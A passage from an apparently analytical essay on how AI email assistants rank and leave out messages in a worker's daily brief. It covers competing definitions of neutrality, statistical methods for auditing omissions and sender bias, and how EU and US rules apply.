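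An employee who tells the assistant to keep things out of her brief usually wants to save time, and sometimes to avoid unpleasant mail. There seems to be no documented case of this doing damage at work, but the damage would be hard to notice, because the assistant would be doing what she asked. A vendor could reduce the risk by making instructions expire, or by listing once a month what each of them had kept out of her brief.

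### When employers may direct attention

There is a strong case for letting employers steer the assistant. They pay for their staff's time and have always directed attention through job descriptions, meeting agendas and bonuses. They may also know things that Dana doesn't, such as a recall that makes one type of pump urgent. In that case, an instruction to put recall notices first would serve her better than her own preferences. Microsoft's argument about mass email also has merit because, as Simon pointed out, a message takes more time and attention from the people who receive it than from the sender.

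This argument supports direction that staff know about. If Dana knows that complaints come first this quarter, she can disagree or check the maintenance channel herself. She can do neither if her employer changes the ranking in secret, which in Bachrach and Baratz's terms is manipulation rather than authority. One test is whether a rule would still serve its purpose if the employer announced it. A rule that puts complaints first would pass, but a rule that leaves out messages about the union would fail because staff would look for those messages elsewhere. Spam filters pass in part, because the employer can tell everyone that the filter exists and what it is for, although publishing its exact rules would help spammers.

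Openness isn't enough for safety complaints. If the valve might not close in an emergency, the people at risk include the crew and perhaps the plant's neighbors, who haven't agreed to let warnings go unread for the sake of a production target. The employer can suffer too, because a plant manager whose bonus depends on output might have fault reports ranked low when the company's owners would want them at the top. People have filtered information for their own ends, as the manager in Pettigrew's study did, but there is no documented case of an AI assistant suppressing a safety complaint.

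In *No Facebook, An Employer Cannot Block the Word 'Unionize' from Workplace Chat*, a response to Facebook's presentation, the Canadian labor law scholar David Doorey (2020) argues that an employer can probably limit a staff forum to certain work subjects, which would exclude unions along with everything else. But if employees may otherwise discuss anything they like there, he argues, blocking only talk about unions would be unlawful in Canada. Law differs between countries, but the same reasoning applies to an assistant's brief. An assistant that reports only on maintenance may leave out a union meeting, but one that covers the summer party and the parking rules and never the union is being used selectively.

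Whistleblowers' messages are harder still, because the accused person may control the assistant. Suppose Dana writes to the compliance officer that a manager has falsified inspection records, and that manager approves the instructions for everyone's briefs at the plant. An instruction to rank "personnel disputes" low could bury her email without mentioning her. This too is only a possibility, but it is a reason to have such messages bypass the assistant and to keep anyone a complaint might concern from setting the assistant's rules.

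Suppression can also become invisible over time. Bachrach and Baratz discuss a president who sends Congress only bills that Congress is likely to pass. All the bills become law, yet the president may have no power over Congress. Similarly, technicians at the plant could learn that notes about the valve get no response and write only about matters that do. An employer who then checked the assistant's records might find that it had passed on every fault report it received.

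## What neutrality could mean

An employer worried that somebody could steer the assistant might ask the vendor for a neutral one. The vendor can easily promise this, because "neutral" could mean at least six things when applied to a brief, and a brief can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

### Six definitions and two messages

1. Arrival order. The brief lists messages in the order in which they came in, and nothing else affects their place.
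2. Indifference to certain features. Somebody lists the features that should not count, such as the sender's rank or nationality. Changing one of these, and nothing else about a message, must not change its place.
3. Proportional exposure. Over a month, each group of senders gets a share of exposure equal to its share of the messages.
4. Fidelity to the worker's goals. The brief contains what Dana would have picked if she had read everything with her own goals in mind.
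5. Fidelity to the organization's declared priorities. The employer publishes a ranked list, and messages about a higher priority come before messages about a lower one.
6. Even treatment of the sides in a dispute. Each side gets equal space, and neither has more reason than the other to call the wording slanted.

Suppose Dana's brief goes out at 8:00 and has room for one more item. In a routine update to all the planners at 7:20, a director wrote that complaints fell by 4% last month and reminded them to avoid stoppages before the shutdown. At 7:50, the technician wrote "valve stuck again." The company has announced that complaints are its top priority this quarter, while Dana's own goal is to keep the equipment running.

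| Definition | Who gets the last place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | The technician if the newest message comes first, the director if the oldest does | An inbox usually shows the newest first, but a queue serves the oldest first |
| Indifference to rank | Either | The director's title can't be the reason for the choice, but the text may favor either message |
| Proportional exposure | Depends on the month so far | The technician gets it if his group has had less than its share |
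| Worker's goals | The technician | A recurring fault threatens the equipment |
| Organization's priorities | The director | The update is about complaints |
| Even treatment | Both or neither | The director wants no stoppages, and the note is a reason for one |

Some of these conflicts would remain whichever two messages were compared. If Dana typed "It's from my manager", one of Microsoft's suggested instructions for Copilot, an assistant could not both obey her and ignore rank.

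Indifference also conflicts with proportional exposure. Suppose technicians send 12 of Dana's 120 daily messages, or 10%. Her brief has 100 lines over 20 working days, so technicians should get about ten of them, if we treat all lines as equally visible. But an assistant that ignored who wrote each message might include only four of theirs based on importance. To reach ten, it would have to add six more because technicians sent them.

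### When some people send more mail

Arrival order favors people who send a lot of messages, though it may seem the safest choice because nobody has to judge anything. Suppose the brief shows the latest five of 120 messages, which arrive in random order. Someone who sent 24 of them has a 68% chance of having at least one shown, compared with 4% for the technician, who sent one.

Proportional exposure has the same weakness. If a department that sends 30 of 120 messages doubles its output, it will send 60 of 150, and its fair share of the brief will rise from 25% to 40%.

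Giving every sender an equal chance would fix this, but each message from a colleague who writes constantly would have a smaller chance than a message from someone who writes once a month. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) describes a similar problem. A newspaper has room to interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and chooses at random. If each candidate has an equal chance, a Republican gets the interview two times in three. If each party has an equal chance, each Democrat's chance is one in four and each Republican's is one in eight. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. A brief can't be neutral both between messages and between senders when some people send more than others.

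### Whether a job title should count

A sender's job title can be a fair sign of relevance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 100 messages from directors contain a request or report a problem, compared with 20 of every 100 from technicians. In both groups, 70% of the messages with a request or problem matter to Dana's work, as do 10% of the rest. So 40 of every 100 messages from directors matter, compared with 22 of every 100 from technicians. An assistant given only the sender's title should rank directors' messages higher.

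But an LLM also reads the text. Once it has identified whether a message contains a request or reports a problem, the sender's job title adds no information in this example, because the chance is 70% or 10% whoever wrote the message. Giving the director's message extra weight would then be a bias.

Real job titles probably do provide useful information. "Line 2 closes on Friday" is a decision when it comes from a director but a guess when it comes from a technician. For "valve stuck again", the technician's title should count in his favor, because he has worked on the valve. An assistant can therefore fairly use a title as evidence of who can decide a matter or who knows about it, but not as a reason to favor senior people in general.

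Dana's clicks are poor evidence of which of these an assistant is doing. She may open every message from a director in case she has to answer for it later, and an assistant trained on her clicks would learn that directors' routine updates are important. To find out, she would have to judge a sample of messages after reading them, preferably with the names and titles hidden on some.

### The dispute over search engines

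Scholars argued about neutral ranking long before office assistants existed. In 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically gave prominence to some sites and excluded others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They doubted that the market would correct this. One cause they identified, as Phillips-Brown explains, was that search engines of that time relied heavily on the number of links to a page. Dominant voices attracted more links than minority ones, so the engines overestimated how relevant the dominant voices were. An assistant that judged a thread by its number of replies could similarly underestimate the relevance of a technician's note that nobody answered.

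Adam and Shivaun Raff started the campaign for "search neutrality" after their British price-comparison site, Foundem, dropped in Google's results. When Google changed its algorithm on June 26, 2006, Foundem fell from the top three results to the 70s, although it kept a top place on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine. In 2017, the EU fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service over rivals.

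The law professor James Grimmelmann thought that the campaigners had no workable definition. Grimmelmann (2011), in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, counted eight meanings in the literature and concluded, "Not one of them works." Three of his objections bear on a brief:

- Treating all sites equally is incoherent, because people use a search engine to tell sites apart.
- Requiring relevant results is too vague for a regulator to enforce.
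- Requiring objectively good results would let somebody else decide what users may see.

He also warned that forcing Google to use a uniform, fully public algorithm would help spammers. Another law professor, Eric Goldman, went further, arguing in *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* that search engine bias is a beneficial result of serving users well.

Arrival order fails as a rule for briefs for the same reason equal treatment does. A brief in arrival order would only repeat the top of the inbox, which Dana can already see.

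The objection to relevance is weaker at work because an employer can ask Dana which of yesterday's messages she needed, while a regulator can't ask millions of people what they meant by a search. Grimmelmann himself, in the later article *Speech Engines*, described search engines as advisors that help users reach their own goals, which is close to fidelity to the worker's goals.

But his confidence in users may not apply to office assistants. A dissatisfied searcher can try another search engine, while Dana's employer may choose her assistant for her. The Raffs could also see where Google ranked their site and compare that with Yahoo's ranking, but the technician never sees Dana's brief. *Does Google shape what we know?* gives another defense of search engines, that they only channel attention to content and don't supply the content. Dana's assistant also writes the line she reads, so that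 defense covers less of what it does.

### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, make a broader argument about AI and politics. By neutrality they mean not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They give several reasons why no system can achieve it:

- A moderate view is also a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right.
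- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility.
- Taking no position favors whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully predict the consequences of an answer or know the intentions behind it, so nobody can verify that it was neutral.
- LLMs learn from data and human ratings that contain biases, and because their output is partly random, even a model that is balanced on average can lean to one side in a particular answer.

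An assistant that took no position on Dana's mail by declining to rank it would leave her with an inbox where the people who send the most messages take up the most space.

Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it, from refusing to answer to having many AI systems with different biases. Two of them resemble definitions on the list above. "Uniform neutrality" means responding consistently whoever is asking, while indifference in a brief concerns who is writing. "Reflective neutrality" means mirroring the user's own leanings, much as a brief could follow Dana's goals. According to Fisher and colleagues, a uniform system can't personalize its answers, and a reflective one may reinforce the user's biases.

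Much of what matters at a plant is factual rather than political, such as whether a valve closes, but Phillips-Brown reaches a similar conclusion without relying on politics. He defines a system as neutral only if nothing outside its aim affects its results. If a search engine aims at relevance, for example, its owner's profits must not affect the ranking. But relevance has several dimensions, such as how informative a page is and how popular its subject is, and there is no single correct way to weigh them. Whoever sets the weights has to draw on something other than relevance, so the ranking can't be neutral.

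The user's purpose sometimes determines the weights, as Phillips-Brown accepts, but not always. Phillips-Brown gives the example of a child who searches for "hurricanes" out of curiosity, with no particular question in mind. "What matters today?" is almost as open. The valve note scores higher on what could go wrong, and the director's update scores higher on how many people will expect Dana to know about it. Her job narrows the choice, but it doesn't determine how much weight a possible breakdown should get.

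Some complaints about bias are still worth making. Phillips-Brown distinguishes values that override relevance from values that complement it. If a vendor ranked its own sales notice above a more relevant fault report, it would be letting profit override relevance, which it could avoid. If two messages are relevant in different ways, some other value has to complement relevance by breaking the tie, and the dispute should be about which value to use.

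### Approval from both sides

A more practical approach is to ask the opposing sides which answers they approve of. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer in two steps. First, they discard any answer if another would win more approval from one side without losing any from the other. Then, from the rest, they choose the answer with the most equal approval from both sides.

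Suppose Dana's assistant could describe the argument about the valve repair in three ways. 90% of the production staff but only 20% of the maintenance staff approve of "The team agreed to defer." 40% of each group approve of "The team discussed the valve." 75% of each group approve of "Most favor deferring; two object that it may not close in an emergency." The vague second summary is as balanced as the third, but more people in both groups approve of the third, so the third is neutral in this sense.

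Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues such as abortion and gun control. On every issue, both sides highly approved of at least one AI answer. The answers closest to the ideal most often gave each side a short paragraph. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% lower than approval of answers that took the participant's side. Without special instructions, GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from liberals on average, while Grok did not.

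The study shows that people who disagree can approve of the same answer, which Fisher and colleagues did not deny. It does not show whether such an answer is neutral in any deeper sense. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact. On a question of fact, such as whether the valve might fail, an assistant that sought the approval of production staff might soften a warning they would rather not read.

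"Even" treatment can also mean proportional treatment. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compared the two online encyclopedias, used LLM judges with an eight-part definition of a neutral article. One part was that the article should present significant viewpoints fairly and "proportionally". In the valve repair thread, a proportional summary would give the objection a sixth of the space, and an equal one would give it half.

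The researchers later removed the definition from the judges' instructions and reran a sample. 86% of the ratings were exactly the same. The judges seem to have already had much the same idea of neutrality, so a vendor that adds a definition to its assistant's prompt may not change much.

### How the US government defines it

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 23, 2025) requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that LLMs must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that they must be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily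 see them.

The order names only DEI as an example, so it fails a test of even treatment, although its wording covers other dogmas too. The budget office dropped the example when it restated the principle in its December 11 guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025). Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. They must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks, and for a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The guidance expires after two years unless the office decides otherwise.

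The order was still in force in autumn 2026, but agencies were using different wording to apply it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the two principles on to its purchasing staff in May. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a Pentagon official called compliance mandatory in an October 20 memo and supplied contract templates.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, chose softer language. Its new contract clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their LLMs answer factually. The GSA can still test a model for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect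 on October 19, and formal rulemaking has yet to follow. It covers document and productivity tools that use an LLM to process government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That would probably include an assistant that reads federal employees' mail.

These rules would do little for Dana even if she worked for the government. An assistant that ranked every technician's note last would favor no ideology, and if it had learned to do so in training, no developer would have intended it. The budget office comes closest to her problem in a footnote, where it writes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. But truthfulness doesn't guarantee a good selection, since a brief can leave out the valve even if all five of its lines are true.

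The exception for judgments that users can readily see is more useful, because it permits open steering but not secret steering.

### Which definitions suit a workplace, and who should choose

Neutrality does not need a single definition. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how senior experts settled on a flowchart for judging whether AI answers are politically neutral. The flowchart sorts each question by type and applies the standards for that type, and the best possible verdict is "approximate neutrality". A workplace could take a similar approach.

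The worker's goals and the organization's priorities are the best standards for choosing what goes into the brief, because a brief exists to help someone do a job. When the two conflict, an employer could reserve some lines for each. If two of the five lines were reserved for whatever Dana would choose, the valve note would no longer compete with the director's update for space.

Indifference works as a limit on both. Neither Dana nor her employer should have the assistant consider a sender's nationality, and a sender's title should count only as evidence of who makes a decision or who knows the subject. Summaries of disputes should treat both sides evenly, but they should include any safety warning even if one side dislikes the wording. Arrival order suits the full inbox, which Dana needs as a fallback. Proportional exposure is a poor target, but checking for it can reveal a problem. If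 technicians send 10% of the messages and get 1% of the lines in the summary, somebody should find out why.

The employer has the best claim to set the organization's priorities, as long as staff know what they are. Dana has the best claim to say what she needs for her own work, which she knows better than the director does. The vendor has the weakest claim but makes many of the choices through its defaults. Phillips-Brown suggests asking whether each value that affects a ranking does so legitimately, and what ranking results. His example is a search company that picks the weights that need the least computing. A vendor might similarly rely on job titles because looking one up costs less than having an LLM read a whole thread, and the technicians would be worse off. At the least, the vendor should publish its defaults and let customers change them.

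The technician has no say under any of these arrangements, although his notes are the ones that go unread. He and his colleagues should help draw up the list of features that must not count. He also needs a way to complain. The federal guidance requires one for people who use an LLM, but the technician only writes to someone who uses one.

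## How neutrality could be audited

A vendor may promise that its assistant treats all senders alike, but Dana can't tell from her five-line brief whether it does. To check, somebody has to know what was in the other 115 messages, or what the brief would have said if one message had been different. Five methods can supply this information, and they test different definitions of neutrality.

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can test |
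|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Submits two versions of a message that differ in one feature | Indifference to that feature; even treatment of the sides in a dispute |
| Blind review | Has judges read a random sample of omitted messages | Fidelity to the worker's goals or the organization's priorities, depending on the judges' criteria |
| Random ordering | Shuffles some lines of real briefs | How much exposure each place gives, which a test of proportional exposure needs |
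| Simulated accounts | Runs the assistant on invented mailboxes | Almost any definition, since the auditor controls the mail |
| Exposure logs | Counts who got which places over several months | Proportional exposure, arrival order and declared priorities |

### Changing one feature at a time

To test whether an assistant is indifferent to job titles, an auditor could run a paired test in four steps:

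1. Collect 400 messages of the kind that planners get, mostly borderline ones. If the assistant would include a message whoever sent it, the pair reveals nothing.
2. Make two versions of each message, one from a director and one from a technician, with the same text and time of arrival.
3. Run the assistant on each version separately, with the same 119 other messages and in the same position, because AlDahoul and colleagues found that a model's choices depend on the order of the list.
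4. Record which versions reach the brief.

Suppose the results look like this:

| | Technician's version shown | Technician's version left out |
|---|---|---|
| Director's version shown | 80 pairs | 60 pairs |
| Director's version left out | 20 pairs | 240 pairs |

The brief included the director's version 140 times (35%) and the technician's 100 times (25%), a net gap of 10 points. The assistant treated 80 pairs, or 20%, differently. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, uses only those 80. If titles made no difference, they should split about evenly, so the test measures how far 60 and 20 are from an even split:

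(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1,600 / 80 = 20

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests and a value above 20 in about 1 in 130,000. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly 6 to 14 points.

An LLM's output is partly random, so some of the 80 pairs would have differed even with identical senders. The auditor can measure this by submitting the same version twice. If 12% of identical pairs get different treatment, randomness explains much of the 20%, but it doesn't explain the net gap, because random differences favor each sender about equally often. The assistant can also be biased when the net gap is zero. If it favored directors on 40 budget messages and technicians on 40 fault reports, the test statistic would be zero, so the auditor should break the results down by subject.

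A gap can be justified, since a sender's job title can be fair evidence of who decides a matter or knows about it. Before the test, planners should pick out the messages for which the sender's role ought to make no difference, such as a reminder that the east gate is closed. Only a gap on those messages counts against the assistant.

A paired test can also check whether summaries treat both sides of a dispute evenly. The auditor writes two versions of the valve thread, one with ten people for deferring the repair and two against, and one with the numbers reversed. If only one summary includes the minority's view, the assistant is favoring a side. A safety objection may deserve that favor, so the auditor should also test a dispute unrelated to safety, such as one about vacation dates.

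### Reading what the brief left out

An assistant could pass every paired test by ignoring fault reports from directors and technicians alike. Somebody has to read the messages it left out to find out whether any were important.

The auditor randomly selects 200 messages that the assistant's brief left out over several weeks and mixes in some that it included, so that the judges can't tell which are which. Two people who know the job then rate each message separately, using written criteria. Depending on whether those criteria come from the planners or from the company's published priorities, the review tests how well the brief follows the worker's goals or the company's.

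Suppose independent judges consider six of the 200 omitted messages important. That share, called the omission rate, is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. Dana's brief leaves out 115 messages a day, so she misses roughly three important ones (115 × 0.03 = 3.45), though the true figure could be anywhere from one to seven.

Even if all five lines of Dana's brief are important, it includes only five of about eight and a half important messages, or 59%, yet the vendor could truthfully advertise that 97% of what its assistant leaves out is unimportant. In that case the brief is too short, and better selection wouldn't help. If the judges find that two of the five lines are unimportant, the assistant could have used those lines for two of the important messages it left out, which is another reason to have the judges rate the included messages too.

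Judges' errors matter a great deal when important messages are rare. If a judge rates six messages in a sample of 200 as important but wrongly marks 2% of the trivial ones that way, about four of the six are mistakes. A second judge should therefore check every message the first one flags, along with some that the first one passed over. Where the judges still disagree, the auditor can report a range. If they agree that six messages are important and disagree about another eight, the omission rate is between 3% and 7%.

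A plain random sample is also poor at detecting bias against a small group. Technicians send about a tenth of Dana's mail, so only about 20 of the 200 messages would be theirs. Even if none of those 20 were important, as many as 15% of all technicians' messages could be. The auditor should draw a separate, larger sample of their messages and correct for the oversampling when calculating the overall rate.

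### Moving lines at random

Suppose technicians' items take places 4 and 5 of a five-item brief every day. They have 40% of the places, but readers tend to pay less attention to lower ones. Researchers who evaluate search engines often give place k a weight of 1/log₂(1 + k), which makes the five weights 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. All five add up to 2.95 and the last two to 0.82, so the technicians' items get about 28% of the exposure. The item in first place gets 34%.

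Whether 28% is fair depends on how fairness is defined. If technicians send 10% of the messages, they get almost three times their proportional share, even though their notes are always at the bottom. If their notes are the most important items in the brief, 28% is too little.

The weights are only a convention, and Dana may read all five lines with equal care. To test this, the company could shuffle the order of non-urgent lines on randomly chosen days and record how often planners open them. If they open 30% of the lines in first place and 12% of those in fifth, fifth place gives 40% as much exposure as first, close to the formula's 39%. If they open lines in all five places equally often, the technicians' share of exposure is 40%. Dana's brief has only 100 lines a month, 20 for each place, so the auditor would have to pool data from many planners. Counting clicks also misses lines that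 people read without opening.

A similar experiment can measure omissions. The assistant adds a sixth line to each brief, labeled as a random pick from the messages it left out, and planners mark whether they needed to see it. Twenty planners would check 400 omitted messages in 20 working days. If they needed to see 3% of those messages, they would find about 12. Dana alone would check 20 and might well find none. The label could influence planners' judgment because it shows that the assistant had rejected the message, but nobody else has to read their mail.

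### Audits with simulated users

Researchers who study search engines and chatbots from outside can't see the companies' records, so they create artificial users and compare what each one receives. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used this method to test four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo) and two chatbots (Copilot and ChatGPT). They ran the tests in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election and again before the US presidential election.

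The researchers used bots that opened a browser, typed at human speed and scrolled through the results. The bots ran at the same time from five EU countries and 15 US counties, and each search started in a fresh browser so that earlier searches couldn't influence it. The queries, such as "who should I vote for", named no party or candidate. The researchers collected about 4,360 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers, then counted the mentions of parties, politicians and issues.

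Auditors can't tell whether a count of mentions is biased until they decide what the count should have been. Damião and colleagues compared Google's results for the European election with three benchmarks. The radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points higher than its share in the polls, 32 points higher than its previous election result and 17 points higher than its share of media coverage.

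The choice of benchmark changed the size of the gap for Google but not its direction. ChatGPT overrepresented the radical right compared with the polls and past results, but an auditor who used only the media benchmark would have found no overrepresentation, because the media already gave those parties a lot of coverage.

In the US, Google's results mentioned both parties about equally, but 83% of the issues in them matter more to Republican voters. Without the economy, which matters to most voters, the figure was 62%.

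The audit counted mentions without regard to tone, so a critical news report about a party counted the same as the party's own website. It also couldn't identify the cause of the pattern, although presentation bias is one possibility. The chatbot sample is small, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a morning brief. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they told three models to act as a news reader's personal assistant and fetch the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics. This produced 504 answers. They ran the same searches on Google News for comparison.

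| System | Average number of outlets per topic |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 |
| Google News | 19.8 |

The models drew on fewer outlets than Google News, though for Gemini the difference could be due to chance. Claude often cited official and campaigning organizations, such as the White House and Human Rights Watch. All three models gave *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* less prominence than Google News did.

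Minici and colleagues also used the Gini index to measure how unequally outlets were represented in each system's output. The index runs from 0 (every outlet appears equally often) to 1 (one outlet gets everything). Only GPT-4o mini was significantly more unequal than Google News. The formula adds up the differences between the counts for every pair of outlets, in both directions, and divides the total by 2n² times the average count, where n is the number of outlets. An auditor could apply it to a brief too. If four departments got 70, 10, 10 and 10 of Dana's 100 monthly lines, three pairs would differ by 60, for a total of 360 in both directions, and the index would be 360 / (2 × 16 × 25) = 0.45. The index would be the same if a different department had the 70 lines, so an auditor also has to check which department has the most.

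The same answers could look better or worse depending on who rated the outlets they cited. According to Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, Claude's sources were slightly less factual than those of Google News. But according to Wikipedia editors' list of reliable sources, all three models' sources were more reliable than those of Google News.

Minici and colleagues then repeated the test with 16 invented readers who differed in age, sex, wealth and politics, and found no significant changes. This doesn't settle whether personalization matters at work, because the models had only a few words about each reader and no history with them, while Dana's assistant can read years of mail.

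### Running an audit inside a company

An auditor inside a company has a big advantage over these researchers. Nobody can list everything Google might have shown, so outsiders have to use benchmarks such as polls. Dana received exactly 120 messages, and an auditor with permission can compare all of them with the brief.

But Dana's history with the assistant makes a controlled test harder. Damião and colleagues used fresh browsers to remove the effects of past behavior, whereas at work those effects are part of what needs testing. An auditor could copy a consenting planner's mailbox, connect the assistant to the copy and change one detail, such as the planner's job title. The auditor would need to isolate the copy from the company's real systems, because some assistants can send and move mail.

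Because of personalization, a company-wide average can also hide a serious local problem. If technicians faced a 40-point gap at one plant and none at the other nine, the average gap would be four points. The auditor should report results for each plant, which takes more test messages.

Privacy is the main obstacle to blind review. Dana can consent to an audit of her mail, but the people who wrote to her haven't. If the auditor lets people withdraw private messages, the sample will lose many of the complaints about managers and messages about the union, which are the ones that somebody might want to suppress. Invented messages on the same subjects can partly fill this gap. An LLM could also rate the real messages so that no person has to read them, but it might miss the same problems as the assistant, since different models often make the same mistakes.

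An audit's results may no longer hold once the vendor changes the model or its instructions, so the company needs a fixed set of test messages to run again after each update. But frequent testing produces false alarms. An unbiased assistant tested monthly at the usual 5% significance level has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). The auditor can use a stricter threshold, or repeat a failed test with new messages before accusing anyone of bias.

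### What the logs record

An exposure log would make many of these tests easier to run. For every message, it would record the arrival time, the sender's group, whether and where the message appeared in the brief, and the versions of the model and its instructions in use. An auditor could then calculate each group's share of exposure over several months, or check how often a message about a low priority outranked one about a high priority.

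Logs can't establish the cause of a difference in exposure. If technicians get less than their share, the assistant may be underrating their messages, or those messages may matter less that month. The auditor would need paired tests and blind review to tell which.

The logs that vendors describe mostly record actions. Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* lists an audit page for Claude Tag, which lets a team use Claude in its Slack channels. Claude Tag works through its own accounts, so its actions appear in the logs of each tool it uses, and administrators can trace an action to its source. They can also monitor activity in Cowork, Anthropic's workspace for agents, and in its add-ins for Outlook and other Microsoft programs. The descriptions cover what Claude did, how much people used it and what it cost, but none mentions messages that Claude read and left out.

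Claude Tag can post a morning summary of open threads in a channel. Everyone in the channel can see both the summary and the threads, so anyone there can check what it missed. Nobody else can check Dana's brief this way, because it is private. If she used Duet through her own subscription, her employer would probably have no log of it.

An employer can rebuild part of the record without the vendor's help by saving each brief and comparing it with the mail that arrived before it. This would show what the assistant left out but not why, whereas Mr. Gates gave reasons for the stories he rejected. It also would not show which version of the model wrote the brief or whether the vendor had changed its instructions. A company has the most influence over the vendor before it signs a contract, when it can ask for notice of updates, a test account and records of omitted items.

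### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, apart from outright bans, on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, includes tools for managing workers among them. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest that most inbox assistants would not qualify, even though they may influence what employees work on.

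The part of the employment category that applies after hiring covers AI systems intended for any of these purposes:

- making decisions that affect the terms of a job, promotion or dismissal
- allocating tasks based on people's behavior or personal traits
- monitoring or evaluating people's performance and behavior

The system is judged by the purpose its provider gives it. Choosing five messages doesn't change Dana's contract, and the guidelines exclude day-to-day decisions that don't materially alter a worker's rights or obligations. They also exempt tools that support workers by flagging possible problems only to the workers themselves, unless the tools are designed to push workers to produce more.

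Small changes in what the assistant does could reverse this.

| What the assistant does | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends Dana a brief that only she sees | Probably not | It supports her and reports to nobody else |
| Tells her manager how quickly she answers mail | Probably | It monitors her behavior |
| Assigns repairs to planners who reply fastest | Probably | It allocates tasks based on behavior |
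| Assigns repairs to whoever is on shift and has the right permit | Probably not | It uses objective criteria tied to the job |

The European Commission's *Employment* supports the third row. Its examples of high-risk systems include one that distributes a law firm's cases using a score that includes how responsive each lawyer is to email.

A vendor can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve the results, because human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. Dividing the work among several programs doesn't avoid it either, since the European Commission would assess linked components together. If the software that writes Dana's brief also supplies information for her performance review, the combination could be high-risk.

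The technician's position is less clear. If a vendor sold an assistant that ranked senders by how often their past reports proved correct, it would be evaluating the technician's performance for a colleague. The exemption covers only tools that report to the worker being evaluated, and the guidelines don't discuss this case.

The guidelines are also still a draft. The Commission presented the draft on May 19, 2026, took comments until June 23 and has no formal timetable for adopting it, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

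Even assistants that count as high-risk have another year before the Act's rules for them apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the *Official Journal of the European Union*, dated July 8, amended the Act, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) it took effect on July 27. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the rules for high-risk uses such as employment will apply from December 2, 2027, and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

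The high-risk duties would help an auditor because they require systems to record events automatically and employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using one. But the law doesn't specifically require a record of omitted messages.

The Act's transparency rules have generally applied since August 2, 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. These rules are about telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Dana already knows that software wrote her brief, and the rules don't entitle her to know what it left out.

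### Recommender rules and works councils

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what users see on a platform. Online platforms must state the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. The largest platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer an option that isn't based on profiling the user. They must pay for an independent audit every year.

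These rules would be useful for a brief, but they don't apply to Dana's inbox. The law defines an online platform as a service that distributes information to the public, while a technician's email goes to recipients he has chosen. A company's internal news feed falls outside the rules for the same reason if only staff can join. Damião and colleagues argue that search engines and LLMs are squarely within the Digital Services Act. That is clear for a large public search engine, but an LLM that sorts private mail is a different service.

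Works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in many European companies, may have more influence over an inbox assistant than either law. A 2002 EU directive gives employees in all but small firms the right to be informed and consulted about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organized. National laws set the details and often go further.

In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Employers must also inform the council in good time when they plan to use AI, and the council can bring in an expert to assess it at the employer's expense.

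Who runs the assistant affects whether a works council can block it. In January 2024, a labor court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT. The employees had their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did with them. If the employer connected an assistant to everyone's mail and gave administrators usage reports, it would probably need the council's agreement.

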